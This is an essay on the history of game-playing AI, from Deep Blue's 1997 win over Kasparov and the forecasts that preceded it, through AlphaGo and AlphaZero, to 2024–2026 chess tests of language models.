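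Kasparov easily won two exhibition games against an experimental version of Deep Thought in October 1989. By 1990, Hsu and two colleagues were at IBM, planning a successor a thousand times as fast. Hsu recalled in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that one of his original goals had been to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran about a thousand times faster. Belle examined 160,000 positions a second in 1980, so he was aiming for roughly 160 million.

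### How Deep Blue chose a move

The 1997 machine had 30 processors working in parallel, each with 16 custom chess chips, 480 in all. Hoekenga (2007), in *Mind over Machine*, gives the usual figure of 200 million positions a second. In their 2002 paper on the machine, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Hsu put the average during the match at 126 million, with speeds near 200 million in quieter positions. Schaeffer's *A Gamut of Games* (2001) gives an estimate of about two positions a second for Kasparov.

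Deep Blue divided each search into three stages. One processor searched the first few half-moves and passed the resulting positions to the other processors. They searched a few half-moves further and passed the positions they reached to the chips, which searched the last few half-moves and applied the evaluation function. In three minutes, Deep Blue could look about 12 half-moves ahead along every line that alpha-beta pruning had not ruled out, and much further along forcing lines.

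At the end of each line of play, Deep Blue's chips followed captures until the position was quiet, as Shannon had recommended. Without that step, a program may give up pawns and pieces for no visible reason, because each sacrifice pushes an unavoidable loss beyond the depth it searches. Programmers call this the horizon effect.

Deep Blue's evaluation function weighed up to 8,000 features of a position, compared with eight in Shannon's formula. For example, it added to a position's score for a rook at the end of an open file (a column with no pawns in the way), where rooks are strong. It added less if an enemy pawn blocked the file, and even less if another enemy piece guarded that pawn. The IBM team set most of these values by hand with advice from grandmasters, and corrected them when practice games exposed a problem.

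Deep Blue could play its opening moves from a book of about 4,000 positions, which grandmasters, chiefly Joel Benjamin, had prepared partly with Kasparov's likely choices in mind. It also had tables that gave perfect play in positions with five or fewer pieces, but no game of the 1997 match got that far. Deep Blue therefore combined fast chips with a great deal of human knowledge, all of it about chess.

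### The matches of 1996 and 1997

Kasparov lost the first game of the match in Philadelphia in February 1996, which made him the first reigning champion to lose to a computer at tournament speed. He then won three games and drew two. IBM improved the machine and put up $700,000 for the winner of a rematch in New York in May 1997.

Kasparov won the first game of the rematch. In the second, the pawns locked together and blocked the long-range pieces, which usually favours people because programs play such positions without a plan. He offered a pawn, expecting Deep Blue to take it, but the machine declined and continued its attack. Kasparov resigned. The next day, people following the match online showed that he could have drawn.

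Kasparov never quite recovered from this. He suspected that a person had helped the machine, though he had no real evidence, and he demanded printouts of its calculations, which IBM withheld until the match was over. After three draws the score was level. In the last game he chose an opening he had not used since 1982, made a mistake on his seventh move and resigned after Deep Blue's nineteenth, losing the match 3½–2½.

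There was no third match. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, published in The New York Review of Books, Kasparov writes that IBM had the publicity it wanted and quickly shut the project down. He adds that he would have liked his chances in a 1998 rematch if he had prepared better.

### What six games can show

Deep Blue scored 58 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of about 60 points under the Elo formula. Six games are far too few to establish a lead that small. If two equally strong players draw half their games and win a quarter each, a six-game match between them will end level 23 per cent of the time, and each player will have a 39 per cent chance of winning it. By a similar calculation, even a machine 100 points weaker than Kasparov would win about one match in ten.

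If Kasparov had taken the draw in the second game and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3. Over the two matches, he scored 6½ points to Deep Blue's 5½, although the machine was better in the second match.

On 11 May 1997, Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in a match under tournament conditions, which gave that milestone a definite date. But as AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) points out, the win does not show that Deep Blue deserved a higher rating than Kasparov. Forecasts of when a machine would be stronger than any person concerned a different event, whose date is harder to determine.

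### Dated forecasts of the 1980s and 1990s

Kasparov made at least three predictions about chess computers, and they became more modest. Asked at a press conference in January 1988 whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, he said, "No way." Ten months later Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title. In 1989 Kasparov said only that no computer would ever beat the world champion. By 1990 he accepted that a machine examining a billion positions a second might beat most grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" He thought the best players could prepare for a machine's particular weaknesses. Deep Blue later beat him while examining about a fifth as many positions per second.

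Hsu and his colleagues expected Deep Thought's successor to beat Kasparov "perhaps as soon as 1992", which was too optimistic. Their reasoning can be reconstructed from the rating trend. Since the 1970s programmers had found that each extra half-move of search added about 200 rating points. With alpha-beta pruning, each extra half-move took about six times the work. The new machine was to search a billion positions a second, up from Deep Thought's 750,000. That is a 1,333-fold increase, and 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 is 1,296, so it should search about four half-moves deeper and gain 800 points. They put Deep Thought at about 2600 and its successor at 3400, which was 500 points above Kasparov's record.

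Deep Blue arrived five years late and slower than planned. At 200 million positions a second, the same rule gives it a rating of about 3200, 300 points above Kasparov. It should have scored about five points out of six, but it scored 3½. A player with that advantage would score 3½ or less in only about one match in forty, so six games are enough to cast doubt on it. Programmers had derived the rule from much weaker machines, and deeper search probably brought smaller gains at Deep Blue's level.

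Kurzweil, an inventor who writes about the future of technology, had forecast in 1990 that the world champion would be a computer "by the end of the decade", as he put it in a column of about 1993. The forecast came true with more than two years to spare. He had compared HiTech's rating of 2400 with the champion's 2800. That comparison was out of date even in 1990, because Deep Thought was rated higher than HiTech, but it did not spoil the forecast because he had allowed ten years.

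The best evidence of what specialists believed is a poll at the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton, in which 43 computer scientists and strong players estimated when a program would be able to defeat the world champion. David Levy and Monty Newborn published the answers in a 1991 book, and a contributor to an online discussion, *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), summarised them. The average, leaving out people who answered "never", was 2005. The median looked to be about 2000, three years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Hsu answered 1994, Levy 2014, and the engineer David Cahlander "never".

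Levy's 1989 answer is odd, because three years earlier he had extrapolated from the programs' 1967–1985 ratings and got a much earlier date. He later remembered that date as 1997, but the graph in the book gave 1994. Either date was much closer to the actual one than his 1989 answer.

Robert Hyatt, the programmer of Cray Blitz, also revised his forecast in the wrong direction. He answered 2000 in the poll, but by March 1993 he thought 2010 to 2020 more likely. He had spent years on the isolated passed pawn, a pawn that no enemy pawn can stop and no friendly pawn can defend. Hyatt could usually tell whether such a pawn would win or lose the game, but his program could not search far enough to find out. He thought that a machine searching 14 half-moves might beat masters and even International Masters, but that Kasparov would survive its tactics and exploit its lack of knowledge. This lack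 of knowledge was a real problem, and IBM's engineers put much of their effort into the evaluation function. Within four years, they had made the machine good enough to beat Kasparov.

The same discussion shows how much the wording of a forecast matters. One contributor guessed 1996 for a single game, which was right, and 2020 for a match. Another guessed 1996 for a game but thought a match would never happen, because no champion would agree to one once machines had begun to win. A third, Steven Edwards, had won $50 by betting in 1985 that a program would reach a rating of 2400 by the end of 1990. He then bet his winnings that a computer would reach world champion status by the end of 1995, which was about sixteen months too early.

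### Extending the rating line

Levy used trend extrapolation, which forecasts by extending a measured series into the future. The calculation needs only two ratings. The first complete chess program, Alex Bernstein's, dates from about 1957, and its rating is commonly estimated at 800. Chess 4.7, which Levy beat in 1978, was rated about 2030. The gain is 1,230 points in 21 years, or about 59 a year. At that pace, programs would gain the remaining 770 points to reach a champion's 2800 in about 13 years, or by 1991.

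The answer depends heavily on the pair of ratings used. The table repeats the calculation with other ratings, including Levy's lower figure for 1978 and the rating of "just above" 1600 that Creative Computing (1984) gives for the best programs of 1974.

| Ratings used | Points gained per year | Line reaches 2800 | Line reaches 2900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 (800) and 1978 (2030) | 59 | 1991 | 1993 |
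| 1957 (800) and 1978 (1850, Levy's figure) | 50 | 1997 | 1999 |
| 1974 (1600) and 1978 (2030) | 108 | 1985 | 1986 |
| 1978 (2030) and 1983 (2203) | 35 | 2000 | 2003 |
| 1983 (2203) and 1990 (2552) | 50 | 1995 | 1997 |

The second row gives exactly the right year by luck. The figure of 800 comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and AI Impacts could find no source for it. Another chart, also without sources, shows a machine above 1000 in about 1950, when no computer could play a full game. The third and fourth rows are wrong because they cover only four or five years. A good new program or a faster computer can account for most of the change over so short a period, and the period in the third row includes the switch to brute-force search.

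The last column corrects for a difference in rating scales. The programs' ratings after 1957 are American, while a champion's 2800 is an international rating. American ratings tended to be higher, which is probably why Hsu and his colleagues put Kasparov's record at about 2900. The correction moves most of the dates by two or three years. Few programs had played enough games against leading players to establish a rating on the human scale, and Regan notes in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that designers had to forecast one.

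Even a perfectly accurate trend line would have predicted only when a machine's rating would equal the champion's. With equal ratings, the machine has an even chance in each game, and someone still has to pay for a match and persuade the champion to play. IBM did both, and without IBM a machine might not have beaten the champion until several years later.

Moravec (1998) published his chart in *Robot* after Deep Blue had won, so it is not itself a forecast. It shows ratings rising from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997. Moravec also reports that machines became able to explore about ten million times as many sequences of moves over those forty years, which helps explain why the line was so nearly straight. Ten million is almost exactly 6^9, enough for nine extra half-moves if each one multiplies the number of sequences by six. By the rule of 200 points per half-move, speed alone should have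 added 1,800 points, and the actual gain was about 1,900. Computing power grew exponentially and each extra half-move required a fixed multiple of it, so ratings rose by roughly the same amount each year.

Good ideas still mattered. Without alpha-beta pruning, each extra half-move takes about 38 times the work instead of six, and the same growth in speed would have added fewer than five half-moves, or under 900 rating points. The rating trend also had no natural stopping point at the level of the best amateurs or the best grandmasters. Levy and Hyatt both had good reasons, based on how people play, to expect progress to slow there, but it did not slow enough to prevent the champion's defeat.

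### When the ratings crossed

Ratings of ordinary chess software rose steadily too. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. The association plays programs against one another on standard hardware. AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps and measured each in years of progress at the earlier rate. None equalled ten years of progress. The largest, in 2008, equalled four, and it came when the association introduced both faster computers and a strong new program, Rybka 3.

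Deep Blue is not on that rating list because it ran on special hardware. The highest-rated program on the list first passed the highest-rated person in 2006, when an earlier version of Rybka reached 2902, above Kasparov's best rating of 2851. In its study of the human range, AI Impacts therefore counts about 49 years from beginner to superhuman play, although on its historic trends page it dates superhuman chess machines from 1997.

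The 2006 date is also uncertain, because Elo ratings predict results only among players who are linked by games, and the programs on the Swedish list had mostly played each other. Adding 100 points to every program's rating would not change the predicted results between them, but it would move the crossing to an earlier year. Still, 2006 cannot be far off for ordinary computers, because a program on a desktop machine won a match that year against Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion. The best programs kept improving at nearly the same rate, and by July 2020 the leader was rated 3558.

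### Whether the standard of intelligence moved

After Deep Blue's victory, the columnist Charles Krauthammer wrote an article called "Be Afraid", in which he compared the machine to an ape that had just straightened its back and spoken its first word. He also suggested that Deep Blue had passed a version of Turing's test, because Kasparov had suspected human intervention in the second game. This stretches the test a long way, since Kasparov could interact with Deep Blue only through chess moves, while Turing's interrogator could also ask about poetry or arithmetic.

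Most commentators tried to reassure people by pointing out that Deep Blue relied on brute force, felt nothing, was not conscious, could do only one thing and could not move its own pieces. David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, thought that consciousness probably depended on the physical material of the brain, so computers were unlikely to have it. His colleague Drew McDermott disagreed with most commentators. He called Deep Blue "a little bit intelligent" and considered brute force one more tool an intelligent machine might use. In his view, saying that Deep Blue did not really think about chess was like saying that an aeroplane does not really fly because it does not flap its wings. Hofstadter had used the same comparison a year earlier to argue that chess did not need thought.

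In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec estimated the brain's capacity at 100 million MIPS (a MIPS is a million computer instructions a second). He put Deep Blue's chips at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, or 3 per cent of a brain, and thought this supported his estimate. The desktop program that beat Kramnik in 2006 needed far less computing power. The computing power needed to beat a champion depends on how good the program is, so it is a poor measure of the champion's brain.

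Some AI researchers have long complained that a task stops counting as intelligent once a machine can do it. People had called chess a supreme test of the intellect for decades, but within days of Kasparov's defeat many of them said it was only calculation. If critics treat every success this way, their claim that machines are not intelligent no longer depends on what machines can do.

People had valued chess as a test of machine intelligence because they assumed that a machine would need the judgement and imagination that human players need. Deep Blue showed that it did not. Daniel Hillis, who designed parallel computers, made a related point in a Newsweek piece that Hoekenga quotes, writing that supremacy at chess had turned out to matter less to being human than people had supposed. It is ordinary good practice to drop a test after learning that something can pass it without the quality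 it was meant to detect.

For chess, the reply is stronger than the complaint because independent evidence supports it. Deep Blue could only play chess, and its evaluation function and opening book were of no use outside the game. This is consistent with McDermott's view, since he claimed only a little intelligence for the machine and admitted that it lacked breadth and flexibility. But the reply can become a habit. Someone who uses it for each new task, without ever saying what a machine would have to do to count as intelligent, no longer has the argument that made it reasonable for chess.

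The complaint also applies to some people more than others. Hsu and his colleagues wrote in 1990, when they expected to win, that the result would "not reveal whether machines can think" and that the contest would instead be between collective human effort and the most able individuals. They kept to that standard afterward, but Kasparov changed his. In 1989 he had said that a machine able to beat the champion could also write the best plays, but after losing to Deep Blue he decided that it was intelligent only in the way that a programmable alarm clock is. His later view is much closer to the truth.

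## Go, AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Go is a board game that began in China more than 2,500 years ago. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines, to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In 1990 Ken Thompson hoped that Go would serve AI better than chess had, and after Deep Blue's victory in 1997 others also turned to Go as a harder test.

Go programs were very weak in the late 1990s. Go players even out a mismatch with a handicap, which lets the weaker side start with several stones on the board. At the end of 1997, three trainee professionals each gave 11 stones to Handtalk, the leading program, and one of them still won, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. The next year, an amateur who had studied Handtalk's mistakes over many games gave a commercial version of the program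 20 stones and beat it.

### Forecasts about Go

In July 1997 Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast in Princeton, told The New York Times that it might be "a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go — maybe even longer". The reporter repeated the remark almost twenty years later in an article that Deccan Herald carried. Hut reasoned that a reasonably intelligent person could learn the game and beat every existing program within months. That was good evidence of how weak the programs were, but not of how fast they would improve, and less than 19 years after his prediction a program beat one of the world's best players.

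Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had designed Deep Blue's chips, predicted the date much more accurately. Reliable Plant's *Brute-force analysis needed to master complex game* describes his 2007 proposal to master Go within a decade using the brute-force approach that had worked in chess. A machine did reach the top within the decade, but by a different approach. Numenware's *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?* had objected that the Monte Carlo method was the most promising direction, and AlphaGo later used that method as part of its approach.

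Rémi Coulom, who wrote the strong program Crazy Stone, told Wired in 2014 that he thought a machine might need about ten more years, though he did not like making predictions, and it took less than two. Other specialists expected it sooner. Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* reports that Michael Bowling, who had essentially solved one form of poker, predicted in early 2015 that it would take five years at most. The paper also points out that nobody had polled the experts rigorously, so the common claim that they expected another decade rests on a few quotations.

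### Why the chess method did not work

*Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) gives more than 250 possible moves per position in Go, against roughly 40 in chess. With perfect alpha-beta pruning, a chess program with 35 moves per position must check 2,449 lines to search four half-moves ahead, while a program with 250 moves per position must check 124,999. To search eight half-moves ahead, the program with 35 moves per position must check about 3 million lines, and the one with 250 must check nearly 8 billion.

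The lack of a simple evaluation function was a bigger problem. A chess program can get a useful score by adding up the values of the pieces, because a side that is a rook ahead usually wins. In Go all stones are alike, and the value of each depends on whether its group will survive, which may remain unclear for a hundred moves. Human players judge this from the whole board, and programmers could not turn that judgement into a formula.

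Without a good way to evaluate positions, Go programs gained little from searching deeper. Faster processors hardly improved them between about 2000 and 2006, according to computer-go.info, although faster hardware had steadily improved chess programs.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search, which researchers developed around 2006, avoids the evaluation problem by playing games to the end, where counting the score is easy. The program repeats four steps thousands of times:

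1. Starting from the current position, it follows the most promising moves in its tree until it reaches a position it has not yet explored.
2. It plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends.
3. It records the win or loss at every position on the path it followed.
4. It adds a new position to the tree.

If a player wins 73 per cent of random games after move A but only 54 per cent after move B, A is probably better. Both sides play equally badly in these games, so the results still contain information about who stands better.

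The program must decide which moves deserve more random games. A common rule, called UCT, picks the move with the highest value of

w/n + c√(ln N / n)

where n is the number of games tried with that move, w is the number won, N is the total for the position and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the program has tried A 80 times with 48 wins and B 20 times with 10 wins. A scores 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84 and B scores 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98, so the program tries B next. B has won less often, but the program is less sure about it. As the results accumulate, the second term shrinks and most of the games go to the better moves. The tree therefore grows deep in a few places, which also reduces the problem of having 250 moves to consider.

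Adding a little knowledge, such as a preference for saving stones from immediate capture, made the random games more informative. In 2009 Fuego, a program from the University of Alberta, beat the professional Chou Chun-hsun in an even game on a small 9-by-9 board. On the full board, programs reached the level of strong amateurs and then improved more slowly. Random games are a poor way to judge a position when a group of stones survives only if its owner finds one exact sequence of moves.

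### AlphaGo's policy and value networks

DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, built AlphaGo by combining this search with neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers, which are adjusted during training until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones.

The policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an internet server, and it learned to predict 57 per cent of the players' moves. A copy then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves that led to wins more likely.

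DeepMind used that improved copy to generate millions of new games, and trained the value network to predict the winner of each game from a single position. This gave Go the evaluation function it had lacked, without anyone having written down what made a position good. When DeepMind announced its results, Coulom (2016) called the value network the most original idea in DeepMind's paper, in *Game Over*.

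During a game, the policy network directed the search towards a few plausible moves. At the end of each path, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one quick simulated game. It could therefore play well while examining far fewer positions than Deep Blue had, according to the British Go Association's *AlphaGo Match against Fan Hui*.

### The matches of 2015 to 2017

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in formal games. It was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. Fan won two of five informal games played at a faster pace.

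Fan was a 2-dan professional, well below the top rank of 9-dan. Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the previous decade, had seen those games and predicted that he would beat AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1. AlphaGo won their March 2016 match in Seoul 4–1. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0.

Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates superhuman Go to 2017, more than 30 years after programs had passed human beginners. Three games against Ke Jie cannot establish which player is stronger, but that October a new version of AlphaGo won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten him.

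### Whether AlphaGo broke the trend

The handicaps that programs needed to beat top professionals are a rough measure of progress. MoGo beat Chou with seven stones in 2009, and Zen beat Masaki Takemiya, another 9-dan, with four in March 2012, a gain of about one stone a year. Since a four-stone handicap is worth about 3½ stones, programs improving at that rate would have drawn level with top professionals in late 2015. Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in 2011 and also got 2015, only a year before Lee lost.

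But progress then stalled. A few weeks before AlphaGo played Fan, Mueller (2015) reported that programs sometimes beat professionals with a four-stone handicap but lost with three. Programs had improved by less than half a stone a year since 2009, and at that rate they would have matched professionals in about 2023. AlphaGo therefore arrived about seven years earlier than the trend as of 2015 implied, though close to when the trend as of 2011 did. Other programs were still far behind. Eight days after AlphaGo's match with Lee ended, Zen beat a 9-dan with a three-stone handicap.

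Just before that match, Brundage argued that hardware explained much of the jump. DeepMind's paper in Nature gives AlphaGo's ratings on different machines. Graphics processors (GPUs) run neural networks quickly.

| Program | CPUs | GPUs | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 32 | 0 | 1929 |
| AlphaGo, one GPU | 48 | 1 | 2181 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 8 | 2890 |
| AlphaGo, as it played Fan Hui | 1,202 | 176 | 3140 |

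AlphaGo led Crazy Stone by 1,211 points, and about four-fifths of that lead, 959 points, came from adding processors to the same program. With one GPU, AlphaGo led by 252 points. That still corresponds to an expected score of 81 per cent, so Brundage understates the difference a little when he calls this version only slightly stronger.

The same paper shows that hardware is not the whole explanation. On one machine with eight GPUs, AlphaGo's rating fell by 474 points without the value network and by 813 without the policy network. The extra GPUs helped because AlphaGo had networks to run on them. Crazy Stone had no such networks, and nobody tested how much it would have gained from a similar increase in ordinary processors.

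Returns to hardware also diminished quickly. Each doubling from one GPU to eight added about 236 rating points on average, while each doubling from eight to 176 added about 56. *Performance Trends in AI* (srconstantin, 2017) likewise observes that AlphaGo's rating grew at most linearly as its hardware grew exponentially. Later versions improved mainly through better training. The version that beat Lee used 48 of Google's specialised chips during play, while AlphaGo Zero, the October 2017 version, used four and beat it 100–0. Much of the computing was now done in training rather than during matches, and OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates that the computing used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold in about five years.

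Rice's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, who drew a different lesson. He argued that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go while adding little to existing technology, so a series of small technical advances need not produce a smooth rise in ability. The stalled handicaps support his claim that AlphaGo broke the trend. But that trend came from small teams using modest machines, while DeepMind had 15 to 20 people and Google's computers. A forecaster in 2015 who extended the trend perfectly could still have missed AlphaGo, because the trend did not account for a large company taking up the problem.

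### AlphaZero

AlphaGo had learned from human games and used some features its designers had chosen for Go. In December 2017, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaZero, which needed neither, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. The same learning algorithm mastered chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

AlphaZero uses one network with two outputs, a probability for each move (p) and an expected result (v). The network begins with random numbers and knows nothing about good play. AlphaZero then plays against itself, running a tree search before every move. Because the search looks ahead, it usually chooses better moves than the network alone would. When the game is over, training adjusts the network to reduce

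(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small term that keeps its numbers from growing too large. Here z is the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and π is the share of the search that each move received. The first part improves the network's prediction of who will win, and the second makes its preferred moves more like those the search preferred. A better network then makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

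DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games and 64 to train the networks:

| Game | Training time | Games of self-play | Opponent | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero, after three days' training | 60 wins, 40 losses |

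Newspapers emphasized that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the best chess programs, after four hours of training. On a single chip, that training would have taken more than two years.

### The argument about Stockfish

Chess programmers objected to the conditions of the match. Both sides had exactly one minute for each move, but Stockfish was designed to spend more time on difficult moves. It had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already searched, very little for a program examining 70 million positions a second. The version used was a year old and had no opening book. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, said that the result was not very meaningful under these conditions.

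DeepMind answered most of the complaints in a fuller paper in *Science* in December 2018. Stockfish now had 32 gigabytes of memory, endgame tables and three hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move. Over 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with a strong opening book.

The critics were partly right. AlphaZero scored 64 per cent in the first match, equivalent to a lead of 100 Elo points, and 57 per cent in the rematch, a lead of about 52. The longer games may explain some of that decline, since strong programs draw more often when they have more time. The hardware was also too different to compare fairly, because AlphaZero ran on four chips designed for neural networks and Stockfish ran on 44 ordinary processor cores.

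### A general method for building narrow players

AlphaZero's learning method was much more general than Deep Blue's design, because DeepMind could switch games by supplying new rules and training again. But each training run still produced a narrow program. The network that had mastered chess could not play Go or discuss either game.

Brundage had already distinguished general methods from general systems in 2016, writing that progress so far was towards "general approaches for building narrow systems". AlphaZero's general method did not have to produce a general system, because its training did not require one network to use what another had learned.

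MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, extended the method. AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out the position after each move, whereas MuZero learned to predict what mattered about future positions. It matched AlphaZero at all three board games and also learned 57 Atari video games, though DeepMind still trained it separately for each game.

Simon and Dreyfus were partly right about skilled play. Both thought that a strong player must be highly selective, and AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. Its network picks out promising moves before the search explores them, much as Dreyfus's human player "zeroes in" before "counting out". AlphaZero learned to do this on digital computers, without the hand-written rules that Simon had expected and Dreyfus had thought impossible.

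AlphaZero supports Hofstadter's speculation that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence no better than Deep Blue did. Its networks give it something closer to an overview of the board than Deep Blue had, but this does not extend to anything beyond the board.

Such a program can still lose games because it lacks a wider understanding. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program that uses AlphaZero's methods. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, mostly by enclosing a large ring of KataGo's stones, a threat that KataGo did not detect until too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program.

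## Language models that play chess

Hofstadter imagined a program that could beat anyone at chess but might prefer to talk about poetry. Language models that could talk about poetry arrived in the early 2020s, but they played chess badly. Engineers train these large neural networks to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in vast amounts of text. That text includes many recorded games and much writing about chess, so the models learned some chess even though their makers had not set out to build chess players.

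### Tests from 2020 to 2024

In 2020, researchers trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on records of recent games of the kind that *The Week in Chess* publishes. *Navigating Human Language Models with Synthetic Agents* (2020) reports that the model never moved a piece off the board but occasionally broke the rules, more often with bishops than with rooks. Small general models without such training did far worse. *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data* (2024) reports that three of them never gave a legal move when asked for one in a given position.

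Larger models could play, but how well depended on the prompt. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct (2023) continued a text instead of holding a conversation. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes a test in which the model receives the record of a game so far and supplies the next move. The record begins with a heading that names Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players. This may help, because a model trained to continue text should produce better moves when the named players are champions than when they are beginners. If the model's move is illegal, which is rare, the testing program plays a random move instead. The usual estimate of the model's rating is about 1800, the level of a good club player.

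Models built for conversation were much weaker when testers asked them for moves in a dialogue. The *LLM Chess Leaderboard* began in 2024 by matching them against a program that picked legal moves at random. Most could barely compete, because they lost by breaking the rules or the instructions, or failed to win within the 200-move limit.

Puzzles gave a more flattering picture. In the spring of 2024, *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024) compared models on the same 1,000 positions:

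| Model | Solved | Illegal answers | Estimated rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.1% | 12.7% | 1790 |
| GPT-4 | 19.5% | 18.3% | 1047 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7.2% | 46.4% | 521 |

GPT-4o's puzzle rating of 1790 does not mean it could play a full game at that level. Solving a puzzle takes a few good moves, while a game may take forty in a row, all of them legal. A model whose moves are legal 98 per cent of the time has only a 45 per cent chance of playing forty moves without an illegal one.

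### What a model learns from game records

A game record such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3" lists the moves but not the positions they produce. To predict the next move well, a network has to infer where the pieces are from the earlier moves. Researchers tested whether a small network would learn to do this from game records alone, without being given the rules. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) reports that 99.8 per cent of the network's moves were legal and that it won 64 per cent of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish, which is rated about 1300. The researchers could also read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal numbers, which showed that it had learned to keep track of the board by predicting text.

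Tracking the board also helps a general model predict moves, but chess is a tiny part of its training, so it does so less reliably. It learns to predict the moves people are likely to play, which are often not the best ones. If it has to answer at once, it cannot try a move, check the likely reply and choose a different move.

Figures for legal moves need careful reading because testers may also count unreadable answers as failures. In one mode of *ChessArena* (2025), OpenAI's o3 gave a legal move only 47.3 per cent of the time, but 51.1 per cent of its answers were in a form the testing program could not read, and only 1.6 per cent were illegal moves. Weaker models had more trouble with the rules. Qwen3-8B-Chess, a small model with extra chess training, chose illegal moves 30.7 per cent of the time, but only 0.2 per cent of the time when the testers listed the legal moves.

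### Reasoning models and the Kaggle tournament

From late 2024, developers trained models to write out long reasoning before answering and rewarded them for correct answers, mostly to problems in mathematics and programming. In chess, such a reasoning model can list the pieces, suggest a move, check that it is legal and look for good replies by the opponent. This is a slow search in words, and it covers far fewer positions than a chess engine does.

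*LLM CHESS* (2025), a paper based on the leaderboard's tests, found that reasoning models did much better than other models, which struggled to score above 50 per cent. By then the testers had added a chess engine with adjustable strength as an opponent, which let them estimate ratings on the chess.com scale. The best model reached only 758, roughly the level of an average online player.

In August 2025 Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data-science competitions, held a knockout chess tournament for eight general-purpose models. The models received the position as text and had no chess engine. Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess* reports that o3 won all three of its matches 4–0, beating xAI's Grok 4 in the final. Kaggle based its ratings on a much larger set of games, with more than 40 matches between each pair of models. Chessdom gives estimated human ratings of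 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4.

The Spectator's chess column called the language models' play "woeful", though it noted that most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves. Almost all the games began with the Sicilian Defence, presumably because people write about it so much.

Google updated the ratings in February 2026, and Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash took the top two places. Kelly (2026) explains in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that language models use pattern recognition to narrow down the possible moves, as people do, whereas Stockfish evaluates millions of positions a second. Simon had expected a machine to become champion by narrowing down moves in this way, but Stockfish remained far stronger than any of these models.

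### Ratings and puzzle scores in 2026

Four tests published in 2026 gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro very different ratings. The first appears in the Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), and the second in Doroshenko (2026), also in *AI Benchmark Digest*. The third is the least reliable because its source, *ChessBench* (2026), is a summary of benchmark results credited to Claude. In the fourth, from Princeton University, each model played 32 games against eight engines (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, 2026).

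| Test | Reported | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Best OpenAI model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Chess Leaderboard, reasoning mode | April | 1874 | – |
| LLM Chess | May | 1511 | GPT-5.5, 1532 |
| ChessBench | July | 1149 | GPT-5.5, 1119 |
| Princeton | October | 2201 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 2071 |

The ratings differ by more than 1,000 points partly because the scales are different. The Princeton team, for example, used the scale of the website Lichess, where ratings run higher than in official tournaments. The tests also have different rules for illegal moves and for how long a model may reason. The 130-point gap between Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol in the Princeton test does not show which is stronger, because 32 games leave a margin of error of 100 points or more either way.

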